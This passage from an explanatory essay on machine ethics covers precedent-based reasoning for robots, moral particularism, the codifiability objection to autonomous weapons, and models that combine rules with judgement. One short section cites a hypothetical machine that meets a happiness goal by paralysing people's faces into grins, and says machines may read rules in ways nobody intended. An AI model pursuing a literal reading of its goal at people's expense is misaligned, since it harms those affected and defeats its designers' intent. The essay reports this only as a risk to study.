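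All this assumes that the case base was consistent to start with. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) points out that real legal case bases may not be. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example with two earlier cases. The plaintiff won the first but lost the second, even though the second had more factors in his favor and fewer against him. In a third case, the first precedent requires a win for the plaintiff and the second requires a win for the defendant.

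A program needs to report conflicting precedents separately from missing ones, because the two call for different remedies. *When Precedents Clash* uses the hierarchy of courts, as lawyers do, so that a higher court's decision can prevail. An army could use rank in the same way, though rank wouldn't settle a conflict between two captains' decisions. The philosopher Ilaria Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* generalises Horty's model to case bases that already contain contradictions.

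### Features nobody has listed

Suppose another soldier in enemy uniform has laid down his rifle but is steering a drone loaded with explosives towards the position. If nobody has listed "steering a drone" as a factor, the program has the same facts as in the second case, and the precedent requires it to hold fire. The test also wrongly indicates that the precedents settle the case, because it can detect new combinations of listed factors but not factors missing from the list.

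The mistake can also kill people on the other side. Suppose a commander once fired on a soldier in enemy uniform because the soldier was advancing. Now another soldier advances in the same uniform, carrying a wounded child. Unless the child counts as a factor, the case base requires the program to fire.

A human judge can distinguish a precedent by pointing to any relevant fact, even one that no court has ever mentioned. The program can do this only after someone has added that fact as a factor. Someone must then recheck the old cases, because if a record doesn't mention a child, for example, there may have been no child, or nobody may have thought to write it down.

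Precedents are more useful when the doubt is about what a word covers. The delivery robot at the park gate may or may not be a vehicle. Suppose the gatekeeper once admitted a mobility scooter because it moved at walking pace, even though it had a motor. The robot also has a motor and moves at walking pace, so he has to let it in unless he can point to a further factor against it, such as having nobody aboard to steer. He can decide this without defining "vehicle", and each decision makes the word's meaning a little clearer.

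### What makes two cases alike

Critics object that people can't begin by comparing cases, because any two cases are alike in countless ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a knife is like a gun if the question is about weapons, and like a teaspoon if it is about cutlery. People already need some standard to know which similarities matter, and that standard seems a lot like a principle.

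One of Lamond's legal examples shows how much can depend on the way a precedent is described. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable even though she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a drink, but it was also something to consume, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure someone if its maker was careless. Describing it as an article for human use would help a later court decide a case about itchy underwear, while describing it as a drink would not.

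Defenders reply that the earlier court's reasons supply the standard for judging which cases are similar. If the court held the manufacturer liable because customers could not inspect the contents, that reason applies to a sealed tin of soup but perhaps not to a loose apple. People can also see why a decision was right without a complete moral theory, just as the commission could agree about experiments without one.

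This reply shows that people can compare cases without a complete theory, but they may still need some standard. In Horty's model, somebody must list the factors and decide which side each one favors before the program can compare cases. A machine that reasons from precedents therefore needs people to make some of the same moral judgments beforehand as Arkin's robot does, though they don't have to rank the factors or anticipate exceptions.

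### Bad precedents

A careless decision can constrain later cases that nobody had in mind. Suppose the commander fires on the third soldier, who has laid down his weapon but is advancing, and gives the advance as his only reason. This establishes {weapon laid down} < {advancing}. Later a man without a uniform throws down a weapon and walks towards the position. Holding fire because of the weapon would now contradict the case base, so the program must fire on a man who may be a farmer. If the commander had cited the uniform and the advance together, the program could still either fire or hold fire.

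The main argument for following even some wrong decisions is that people can then predict what courts will do and plan around it. This has some force for machines, since people near an armed robot have a strong interest in knowing what it will do. Equal treatment doesn't justify following wrong decisions because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, a mistake in one case is no reason in itself to repeat it in the next. Equality is a better argument where two answers were equally good and the court had to pick one.

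Courts can also contain a bad precedent. Some can overrule it, and no court has to extend it by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an old common law doctrine under which a man who forced sex on his wife was not guilty of rape. In the twentieth century more and more people saw the doctrine as outdated and wrong, and nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

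Distinguishing is a less reliable remedy. On Lamond's account, a court that thinks a precedent was wrong may distinguish it only if the new case differs in a way that provides a stronger reason against the earlier outcome than the original facts did. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons.

One advantage of software is that a mistaken decision can be deleted. Every priority in Horty's model comes from a particular decision, so deleting the decision also deletes its priorities, unless another case supports them. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a hundred robots that share a case base could all repeat it in one afternoon.

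### Norms for a robot childminder

Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire their norms through decisions of this kind. In a 2023 talk on this approach, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto calls it a hybrid. People decide particular situations and give their reasons, and the formal model turns these into a ranking that a machine can apply. Other researchers have tested programs on ethics cases or collected cases for language models, but this proposal takes its method from the common law.

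The norms grow piecemeal, because nobody has to write a complete code before the machine starts work, and different people can contribute decisions. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), a research seminar report, includes a summary of the project, on which Eric Pacuit also works. The summary mentions a robot childminder as a possible application.

Suppose a mother lets her son have ice cream before dinner because it is his birthday. A week later his father refuses him ice cream, although he asked nicely, because he has already had sweets. A robot that follows these precedents can now grant another birthday request before dinner and refuse another polite request made after eating sweets. But if the boy asks before dinner on his birthday after eating sweets, either answer is consistent with both decisions, so the robot should ask a parent.

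The parents may not like every result. If the father thinks dinner matters more than birthdays, he can't decide the next birthday that way without contradicting the mother's earlier ruling. Whoever decides first sets the policy, unless the family has a procedure for overruling past decisions, similar to appeals in a court system.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies moral reasons to agents that learn by trial and reward. It represents an agent's reasons and their priorities in default logic, a logic of rules that can be overridden. The agent can consider expected outcomes when it ranks its reasons, and it then chooses among the actions that comply with the resulting moral constraint. This could help where precedent permits either decision, although the ranking would be only as reliable as the agent's predictions.

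The Vienna research funder WWTF describes a project called AXAIS, led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as case-based reasoning does. Both methods are relevant to traffic law. In the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, Louise Dennis describes formalising the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers to "be considerate to other road users". A programmer can't get a precise condition from that phrase by reading it more carefully, but people can decide whether a particular driver was considerate and give their reasons.

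## The case that moral judgement cannot be codified

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that a moral reason always favours the same side, as a factor does in Horty's basic model. He thinks moral thought does not depend on principles. His opponents, the generalists, hold that it depends on a suitable supply of them.

If Dancy is right, the rules people write for a machine could fail even if they list every relevant feature, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case might count against it in the next.

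### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's main argument rests on holism about reasons, the claim that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or against the act, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. A remark's humour is usually a reason to make it, and an especially good one when the mood is too gloomy. But the humour may be no reason at all if the remark would also offend someone, and during a minute's silence it is a reason to keep quiet.

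This goes further than the familiar idea that one reason can outweigh another. Suppose something looks red to you, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. If you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. *Moral Particularism*, Dancy's own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the look is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, not even a weak reason that is outweighed.

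Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently from other reasons, especially as nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. Ross holds that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, but Dancy asks what follows if someone has promised not to keep his next three promises. Dancy also imagines a torturer sweating over his work. Wiping the torturer's brow would be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

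In war, too, a feature that normally counts in favour of an action can count against it. A red cross on an ambulance is normally a strong reason to let it through a checkpoint. But suppose the guards know that gunmen have just stolen an ambulance and packed it with explosives, and that it is the only one in the district with a red cross instead of a red crescent. The red cross is then a reason to stop the vehicle.

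Holism threatens the argument that twenty rules, one for each feature, could cover a million combinations. Each rule would have to state how its feature counts alongside every combination of the other nineteen, of which there are 2^19, or 524,288. Most of these combinations presumably make no difference, but whoever writes the rule has to know which ones do.

Some generalists reject the examples, saying that lying still counts against a bluff in a game of bluffing but the players' harmless fun outweighs it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists answer that this reply assumes the point in dispute. It is hard to imagine a poker player who thinks of each bluff as a small wrong outweighed by the fun.

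The philosopher Roger Crisp has a better defence. He accepts that lying can count for or against an act, but holds that dishonesty always counts against it, and that a lie is bad when it is dishonest. Particularists have counterexamples to this kind of defence too, such as an officer who is cruel to recruits in training because they will soon be in battle. Even if Crisp is right, his view doesn't help a programmer much, because a machine can check whether a statement is false more easily than whether making it was dishonest.

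### What the virtuous person knows

John McDowell came to a similar conclusion by thinking about virtue. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), he considers someone who tries to turn a decent adult's moral outlook into a set of rules. However subtle the rules, McDowell thinks, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong" (quoted by the legal scholar John Danaher on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions). McDowell credits Aristotle with the thought that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part.

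The word "strike" is important because if the rules contained everything the person knew about how to behave, she would have no grounds for thinking that they had gone wrong. Since she can recognise the failure, she must know something the rules leave out. McDowell thinks she knows what to do because upbringing and experience have taught her to see situations in a distinctive way. For example, a good host notices that a guest has gone quiet and changes the subject, but probably couldn't write instructions that would get a tactless person to do the same at the right moments.

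Generalists reply that grammar has rules, yet people can often see that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. The host may likewise be following principles she has never put into words. So her skill doesn't show that no principles exist, though it does make it less likely that she could dictate them to a programmer.

### No rule applies itself

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general difficulty about rules in *Philosophical Investigations*. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series of numbers by adding 2. The pupil reaches 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil thinks he has been going on in the same way. The teacher could add another rule, such as "do after 1000 what you did before it", but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. No rule contains the criteria for its own application, so eventually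 someone must apply a rule correctly without another rule to explain how.

Badea and Artus argue that the same difficulty applies to machines, and they call it the Interpretation Problem. Any rule is open to countless interpretations, and a clever machine may find one that fits the words but nobody wanted. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine meant to make people happy works out that happy people smile, and paralyses everyone's face into a grin.

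A rule against harming people has the same weakness. Badea and Artus point out that new technology can create kinds of harm that didn't exist when someone wrote the rule, and the rule can't determine whether they count. They add that a machine that interprets its instructions strangely is more dangerous the more power it has to affect the world. If a chess program does this, only its chess is affected.

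The argument proves less than it may seem to. It applies to every rule, including "add 2", yet pocket calculators can add 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the argument would make particularism true wherever people use concepts or reason at all. If Kant's moral law were no worse off than the rules of logic, his followers would have little to worry about. "Add 2" works because people agree about how to apply it in practically every case. They agree much less about how to apply "harm", especially to new kinds of harm, so the argument is most damaging there.

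Badea and Artus suggest that designers should give a machine values, such as honesty, and correct its behaviour as it goes along, instead of trying to define those values completely in advance. Some of its goals, such as winning its trainers' trust, could depend on how people respond to it. But dishonest people can win trust too, so someone would still have to judge whether the machine deserved it.

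### The objection to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use these ideas against weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted an objection that better technology could not remove, and that would not condemn driverless cars just as strongly. Danaher sets out their first argument like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
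2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

To argue against using the weapons, they also need a premise from the ethics of war, that those who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

Purves and colleagues focus mostly on the second premise, citing McDowell and Dancy. They also draw on philosophers who accept moral principles but think applying them requires moral judgement, so the argument depends less on particularism than it first appears. If applying a principle requires moral judgement, a programmer can't produce that judgement by encoding principles.

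They say much less about the first premise, which they seem to find fairly obvious because programmers give robots step-by-step instructions. They cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. They admit they may be wrong about morality or about machines, but say that if they are right, their claims "hold for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

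One reply is that a weapon without moral judgement might still do less wrong than a soldier who has it. Danaher imagines a soldier who knows when it is right to attack but is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine that understands nothing about morality picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but if real error rates were similar, it would be hard to justify the soldier's additional victims on the grounds that he has moral judgement. Such a machine would also meet the standard that Lin and colleagues set for military robots.

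Purves and colleagues concede some of this and fall back on the separate objection that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. A later paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that this objection is unsound.

### Principles that state their own conditions

Other philosophers dispute the second premise. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism, even if true, doesn't show that morality is uncodifiable. A rule can allow a feature to count for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as the rule states the conditions under which the feature counts each way.

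A promise may be no reason to act if someone extracted it by threats or fraud, if the promised act is immoral, or if the person you promised has released you. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, describes a principle that includes these conditions. The fact that you promised is always a reason to act, provided that you promised freely and knew what you were promising, that the act is permissible, that nobody has released you, and so on until the list is complete. This principle has no exceptions, even though a promise is a reason in some cases and not in others, as holism allows.

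McKeever and Ridge think that Kant's ethics already had this form. Kant arguably held that advancing someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. The amended park sign, with its exception for emergencies, has a similar form.

Dancy's first answer is that the long principle no longer describes a reason. The fact that nobody threatened you is an enabling condition, which allows your promise to be a reason but isn't itself a reason to keep it. He thinks the finished principle only guarantees that it contains a reason, and he asks why a reason should need a guarantee. This is a fair question about what explains right and wrong, but a programmer doesn't have to answer it, because a robot can keep the right promises without identifying which part of the principle is the reason and which part is the guarantee.

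Dancy's second answer is that if reasons are as variable as holism allows, they would fit a set of principles only by "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were the same thing as pleasure without malice, for example, it would be no accident that a sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain did not count as good.

McKeever and Ridge argue that the list of conditions must end, because a person with practical wisdom can judge reliably across a full range of new circumstances. Her mind is finite, so she could not do this if an unlimited number of things might cancel a reason or restore a cancelled one. They conclude that there must be a finite number of reasons and conditions, that these work in regular ways, and that she must grasp them at least implicitly.

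The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this argument. Schroeder points out that people regularly gain knowledge of other subjects without principles, and doubts that anyone is as wise as the argument requires. Thomas denies that a person must rule out every possible complication to know something. You can know that your car is outside without checking that nobody has towed it in the last five minutes. Leibowitz thinks that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new circumstances.

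Leibowitz's objection weakens the argument, but it also weakens the particularists' case for relying on judgement. They recommend judgement because rules fail in cases that nobody foresaw. If the judgement of wise people can fail there too, replacing rules with judgement may not help with the newest dilemmas.

McKeever and Ridge could also prove their case without helping anyone who builds a robot. They would have shown that a complete list of conditions exists and that wise people implicitly grasp it, but not that anybody could write it down, as an army would need to do before installing it in a robot.

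Väyrynen describes another kind of principle, which doesn't need a complete list of exceptions because it refers to the consideration that explains both them and the rule. Perhaps, for example, inequality is bad when it is unfair. Then inequality that results from people's own choices may not be bad, and nobody has to list it as an exception. A park sign could similarly admit any vehicle whose errand justifies the danger to people on foot. This would let in the vet on the way to an injured horse, whom the three park rules kept out, but the gatekeeper would have to judge whether the errand justifies the danger.

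So generalism can be true even though moral judgement cannot be codified. Väyrynen notes that generalists readily accept that applying principles takes judgement. Only people who want to put the rules into a machine need rules that work without it.

### How anyone could learn what "right" means

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that we could not learn moral words if right acts had no pattern. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, their argument starts from supervenience, the idea that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. If two possible worlds are alike in every natural respect, including people's thoughts, the same acts are right in both. Both particularists and generalists usually accept this.

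Now take every possible right act and describe it and its surroundings completely in non-moral terms. Call the descriptions N1, N2, N3 and so on. Given supervenience, anything that fits one of them is right. It follows that this statement is true:

If an act is N1 or N2 or N3 or ..., then it is right.

This isn't yet a moral principle, because it is endlessly long and the descriptions include irrelevant facts, such as whether someone acted east of Hollywood. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples. If those examples had nothing in common with other right acts, nobody could apply the word to a new one, yet people do this all the time. Jackson and his co-authors conclude that right acts must have something in common, and that a statement connecting this common feature with rightness is a moral principle.

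This is a serious challenge to particularists, because it starts from an ability they also claim to have. An adolescent who sees the importance of tact on one occasion can be tactful on others. If she hasn't learned a principle, particularists need to explain what she has learned.

Dancy's answer uses the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes. People learn the word "bird" by picking up what is typical of birds, such as flying and having feathers and wings. Penguins can't fly and some chicks have no feathers, but they have enough of the typical features to count as birds. Dancy suggests that people learn "right" in the same way, without finding a feature that every right act shares.

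Dancy also compares moral knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and". The word joins two separate claims in "it was cold and it was raining", but not in "two and two make four". It joins nothing when a parent who finds a child playing downstairs in the middle of the night says, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand all these uses, and new ones, in his view without comparing each to a central meaning. Someone who understands cruelty likewise knows a range of differences that it can make, and can recognise a new one.

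The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether "right" works like "bird". But even if it does, Dancy's account may still depend on a rule. "Anything with at least three of these five features is a bird" is a rule, and a computer could apply it easily. To keep his position, a particularist has to say that the pattern people learn is too complicated, or too dependent on context, for anyone to state. That is quite plausible, because most people can recognise a friend's walk from across a street but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

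Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore seem right that there must be something to learn. But that doesn't mean anyone can write it down, and machine designers who rely on written rules need someone to do so.

### Training instead of writing

This distinction raises a problem for the first premise of the argument against autonomous weapons. Danaher objects that a programmer doesn't have to state moral principles if a machine can infer its own from a large set of sample cases. He also mentions copying a human brain into a computer, though he admits that this technique is at an early stage. The premise looks weaker now than it did in 2015, because developers build many AI systems by training them on examples.

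A defender of the premise could say that a trained system is still a program and its millions of numbers are a kind of code, but this changes the meaning of "codifiable". McDowell and Dancy give reasons to doubt that people can state moral judgement in rules and apply them mechanically. They don't rule out a physical process that produces good moral judgements, as human brains presumably do. So the first premise is doubtful if "codifiable" means that people can state the rules, and McDowell and Dancy give little support to the second if it means that some program could make good moral judgements.

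Particularism is therefore an argument against hand-written rules such as those in Arkin's governor, at least as a complete guide to what a machine should do, and against binding precedents. Dancy thinks that people can learn from an earlier case that a feature might matter in the next one, and should check whether it does, but can't conclude that it must. A commander who reasoned like this would treat the case of the soldier who laid down his weapon as a useful reminder, whereas under Horty's model he would have to hold fire on the next soldier who did the same.

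Whether a system trained on cases could judge well remains an open question. Some researchers have tried to build one, among them Marcello Guarini, who used small neural networks. Holism gives some support to this approach, since such a system can learn how features interact without anyone having to describe the interactions. But holism also raises a worry, because the system may miss interactions that don't appear in its training cases. Suppose it learns from ten thousand promises, all made freely. It will probably learn that promises count, but nothing in those cases shows that threats would make a difference, so it may well tell someone who was blackmailed into a promise to keep it.

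People face a version of this problem too. Väyrynen worries that if experience teaches only which features might matter, it leaves the verdict on a new case open and is too weak to produce reliable judgements. A person who has never come across blackmail can at least imagine being threatened, and may see at once that the promise no longer counts. Particularists haven't explained how she does this in enough detail for anyone to build a machine that can do it.

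## The case for rules in recurring cases and judgement in new ones

A person can agree with Dancy about hard cases and still want a written rule about stopping at red lights. Many workplaces already combine rules and judgement in roughly this way. For example, a night nurse gives the doses on the drug chart without reassessing what each patient needs, but rings the doctor if someone develops a rash.

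### Equity

Aristotle held a version of this view. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the irregularity of human affairs and doesn't blame the law or the lawmakers. When an exception comes up, he thinks a judge should correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit a stone.

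Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with iron. If a man wearing a ring hits somebody, he is guilty of the graver offence by the letter of the law, but the lawmakers weren't thinking of rings. They could have tried to specify the sizes and kinds of iron, but Aristotle thinks a lifetime would be too short to list them all.

Equity works well for the ambulance because it is easy to guess what the park's rule-makers would have said. It helps less when they would have had no answer. In 1958, for example, they might have disagreed about a knee-high delivery robot, or not known what one was.

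### Two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare offered a method for such cases in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he calls the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, such as keeping promises and not lying. At the critical level, they put these principles aside and work out what would be best for everyone affected. To do this, they imagine themselves in each person's position and give equal weight to everyone's preferences.

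Hare imagines two characters. The archangel knows everything and has no bias, so he needs only critical thinking. The prole cannot think critically and has to rely on principles. Real people fall between the two and have to judge which one to imitate on a given occasion.

People need critical thinking to decide what to do when their principles conflict or don't fit an unusual case, and also to choose those principles. Hare recommends principles that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, given the situations people actually face. A story in which only a lie can save a city is therefore a poor argument against teaching children to be honest.

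Hare was a utilitarian, but someone who isn't can keep his two levels and use a different method at the upper one. For example, she could follow ordinary rules most of the time and weigh Ross's seven duties when the rules fail.

### Rules that cover too much and too little

Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why there are always more exceptions to a rule. A rule picks out a type of act because acts of that type usually have some good or bad effect. For example, a restaurant owner might ban dogs because they tend to bother customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a placid old dog that would sleep under the table. It is also under-inclusive because it allows a pet bear.

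The owner could replace the ban with "nothing that bothers the customers may come in". That rule would match her purpose perfectly, but the waiter would have to work out for himself what bothers customers, which the ban was meant to spare him.

For the same reason, Schauer defends accepting occasional bad results, as he does with the park sign. If the waiter enforces the ban only when he already thinks doing so would keep customers happy, the ban makes no difference to what he does. Whether the ban is worth excluding the placid dog depends on how often it gives the wrong result and on who would decide without it.

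### When a rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards, which he distinguishes by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, whereas a court decides after the fact what a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" requires. Rules typically cost more to make, because someone has to find out what the limit should be. Standards tend to cost more to use, because every driver and every court has to work out what is reasonable.

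Whether a rule or a standard costs less therefore depends on how often people will use the law. Suppose a rule costs 100 to make and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 20 to make and 5 each time. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 20 + 5*n*. The two totals are equal at 20 uses, and after that the rule is cheaper.

The example so far assumes that the rule never gives a bad result. Suppose instead that it gives one in every ten cases, and that each bad result does damage of 20. The average damage per use is then 2, and the rule now needs 40 uses to break even.

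| Number of uses | Rule that always fits | Rule that misfits one case in ten | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 115 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 160 | 120 |
| 40 | 140 | 220 | 220 |
| 200 | 300 | 700 | 1,020 |

If the rule misfits one case in five, each use costs 5, the same as a use of the standard, so using the rule never makes up for the extra cost of making it. But people also make mistakes when they apply standards. If they get one case in twenty wrong, and each mistake does as much damage as a misfit, each use of the standard costs 6. The rule that misfits one case in ten is then cheaper overall from the 27th use.

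Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A driver can read the speed limit on a sign, but can only guess what speed a magistrate will later call reasonable. He also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule doesn't have to be crude, since lawmakers can add exceptions if they are willing to do the extra drafting. The park's rule could include an exception for vets, for instance, if they came often enough to justify the work.

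This favours the mixed view, because writing a rule for a situation that will arise only once is usually a waste of effort. However, frequency matters less when a single mistake would be terrible. Governments have detailed procedures for launching nuclear weapons, although they hope never to use them, and few people would want to leave the decision to a submarine captain's judgement. Developers of AI systems face a similar choice between giving a system fixed rules and relying on its judgement.

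### Arguing for a violation

An agent that may break rules needs a way to decide when to break them. In 2017 the computer scientists Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil proposed one based on the values that norms protect. Their agent builds arguments for possible acts. Each argument recommends an act in a given situation because its result would promote a particular value. The agent then looks for objections, such as that the act would damage another value or that a different act would do better. It uses a ranking of values to settle the dispute.

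The method draws on the formal theory of argument in Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, in which an objection fails if the argument it attacks promotes a higher-ranked value. At the park gate, the argument for driving in to save the patient's life conflicts with the argument for staying out to keep walkers safe. An agent that ranks the patient's life above the walkers' safety will drive in.

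Sometimes the ranking of values makes no difference. Suppose the only objection to driving into the park is that walkers might get hurt, and a warden answers that she has cleared the path. The objection and the answer both concern the walkers' safety, so the answer defeats the objection under any ranking, and the argument for driving in stands. Bench-Capon calls arguments that stand under every ranking "objectively acceptable".

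Bench-Capon and Modgil's agent also considers how to break a norm. An ambulance driver who has decided to enter the park can still go at walking pace and keep off the playground. A plain exception on the sign would let the ambulance in but give the driver no such guidance. Because the agent's arguments are explicit, other people can also see which value it put first and complain if they think it was the wrong one.

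But somebody has to choose and rank the values. A fixed ranking is itself a sort of rule, and may fail in a case that nobody considered. The agent also has to predict the results of its acts, which may be difficult in an unfamiliar situation.

### Less weight for rules in new situations

Szabo and Modgil apply a similar idea to whole moral theories. Their agent is unsure which theory is right, so each theory scores every action and is weighted by how much support it has. The agent takes the action with the highest weighted average. They propose adjusting the weights to suit the situation, and giving rule-based theories less weight in new situations because the rules may not have been made with anything similar in mind. In their example, a rescue robot that follows one of Asimov's laws might stop a bystander from cutting open a casualty's windpipe to help the casualty breathe.

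Here is how this might work for the ambulance, with made-up numbers. Under a theory based on rules, which has a weight of 0.7, keeping the ambulance out scores 5 and letting it in scores 0. Under a theory based on consequences, which has a weight of 0.3, keeping it out scores 0 and letting it in scores 10. The weighted averages are 3.5 for keeping it out and 3 for letting it in, so the agent keeps it out. If the agent halves the weight of the first theory because the situation is new, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, they become about 0.54 and 0.46. The averages are then about 2.7 for keeping the ambulance out and 4.6 for letting it in, so the agent lets it in.

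This assumes that the agent knows the situation is new and that the theory based on consequences keeps its full weight. Szabo and Modgil think that such theories deserve less weight when the wider consequences are uncertain, as they often are in new situations. If the agent halves both weights and rescales them, they return to 0.7 and 0.3, and the ambulance stays out. But the effects of admitting an ambulance to the park are easy to predict, so the agent has no reason to halve the weight of the consequence-based theory. It would have a reason if it were deciding whether to release the first genetically altered mosquito.

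The adjustments can also differ from one action to another, so the agent might not rank one action above another even when every theory scores it higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which people who study how to combine preferences usually take for granted. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of methods like theirs.

Their example involves limited computing power rather than newness. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which is scarce because the country is under blockade. A theory that considers only consequences scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. A two-level theory like Hare's scores them at 4 and 3, so both theories favour the insulin. The first theory has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Because the robot cannot calculate consequences reliably, it reduces the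 weight on any score that depends on such calculations to a tenth. Only the two-level theory's score for the patient keeps its full weight, because it comes from a rule about saving lives.

For the insulin, both theories lose the same proportion of their weight, so rescaling brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4, and the average is 2.2. For the patient, the weights become about 0.13 and 0.87, and the average is 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though both theories rate the insulin higher.

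Szabo and Modgil don't think this is a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The theories' agreement about the insulin does deserve little trust, since both rely on the same doubtful forecast about the blockade, but the arithmetic doesn't reflect this, because rescaling cancels the penalty for the insulin. The patient gets the higher average because the two-level theory scores both options highly and has most of the weight only for the patient. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, it favours the insulin by as much as before, but the averages become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. An agent's choice between a patient and a box of insulin shouldn't depend on where a theory's scale happens to start. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to use these particular formulas.

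### When people accept queue-jumping

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied how people decide when it is acceptable to break a familiar rule, the one against jumping queues. They recruited 407 people online and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to stories about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, with 25 stories in all. In one, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants another. In others, somebody needs to throw up immediately, or has a flight that leaves in three hours.

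Participants said yes or no when asked whether the person could skip the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off this would leave the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and rated the outcome if everyone in that situation did the same. Half of them gave the ratings before the verdicts, and the order had no detectable effect on the verdicts.

The share of participants who accepted the queue-jumping varied gradually across the stories. Neither a flat ban nor a ban with an exception for people who don't want what everyone else is queuing for would produce this pattern. Participants were less likely to accept queue-jumping that they thought would leave others worse off. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most closely related to their verdicts. How much the queue-jumper stood to gain had no clear influence.

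Awad and colleagues conclude that people combine fast judgements based on rules with slower thought about who would lose and what everyone could agree to, which is close to Hare's two levels. Part of their evidence for the fast judgements is that verdicts about the airport differed from those about the other two places, as if the location alone sometimes settled the matter. This evidence is weak, because the airport stories also gave different reasons for skipping the queue. Averages can also mislead. If 60 per cent of people would let the customer fetch a spoon, they may all be following a strict rule that allows it, while the rest follow a strict rule that forbids it.

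In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, a later study of individuals, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 49 people clips from a video game with 39 different maps. In each clip, eight characters queue for water, and one leaves the queue and goes straight to the water. Every participant found this acceptable on at least some maps, so none of them treated the rule against queue-jumping as absolute.

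The researchers measured the move's effects on the other characters, such as longer waits. They also simulated what would happen if all eight characters felt free to head straight for the water. A statistical model that used all of this matched the average verdicts closely, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the simulation, the correlation was 0.84. The simulation helped predict the individual verdicts of 64 per cent of the participants.

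On one map, the only well is at the end of a narrow path, and a character sneaks in ahead of the queue. This slightly improves the overall outcome and does the others little harm, but participants still judged it wrong. If all eight characters had tried it, they would have blocked the path.

The participants had never seen these maps before, so the experiment is some evidence that people can judge unfamiliar exceptions. However, queues themselves are familiar, and only an imaginary bucket of water was at stake. *How universal is universalization?* points out that the evidence for this kind of reasoning about rule-breaking comes only from English-speaking residents of the United States.

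### Exceptions in one's own favour

Critics of the mixed view object that people who are allowed to set rules aside will do so too often, and mostly when it suits them. A driver who is late for work, for example, can easily convince himself that his case is special. The queue experiments don't test this objection, because the participants were judging other people and had nothing to gain.

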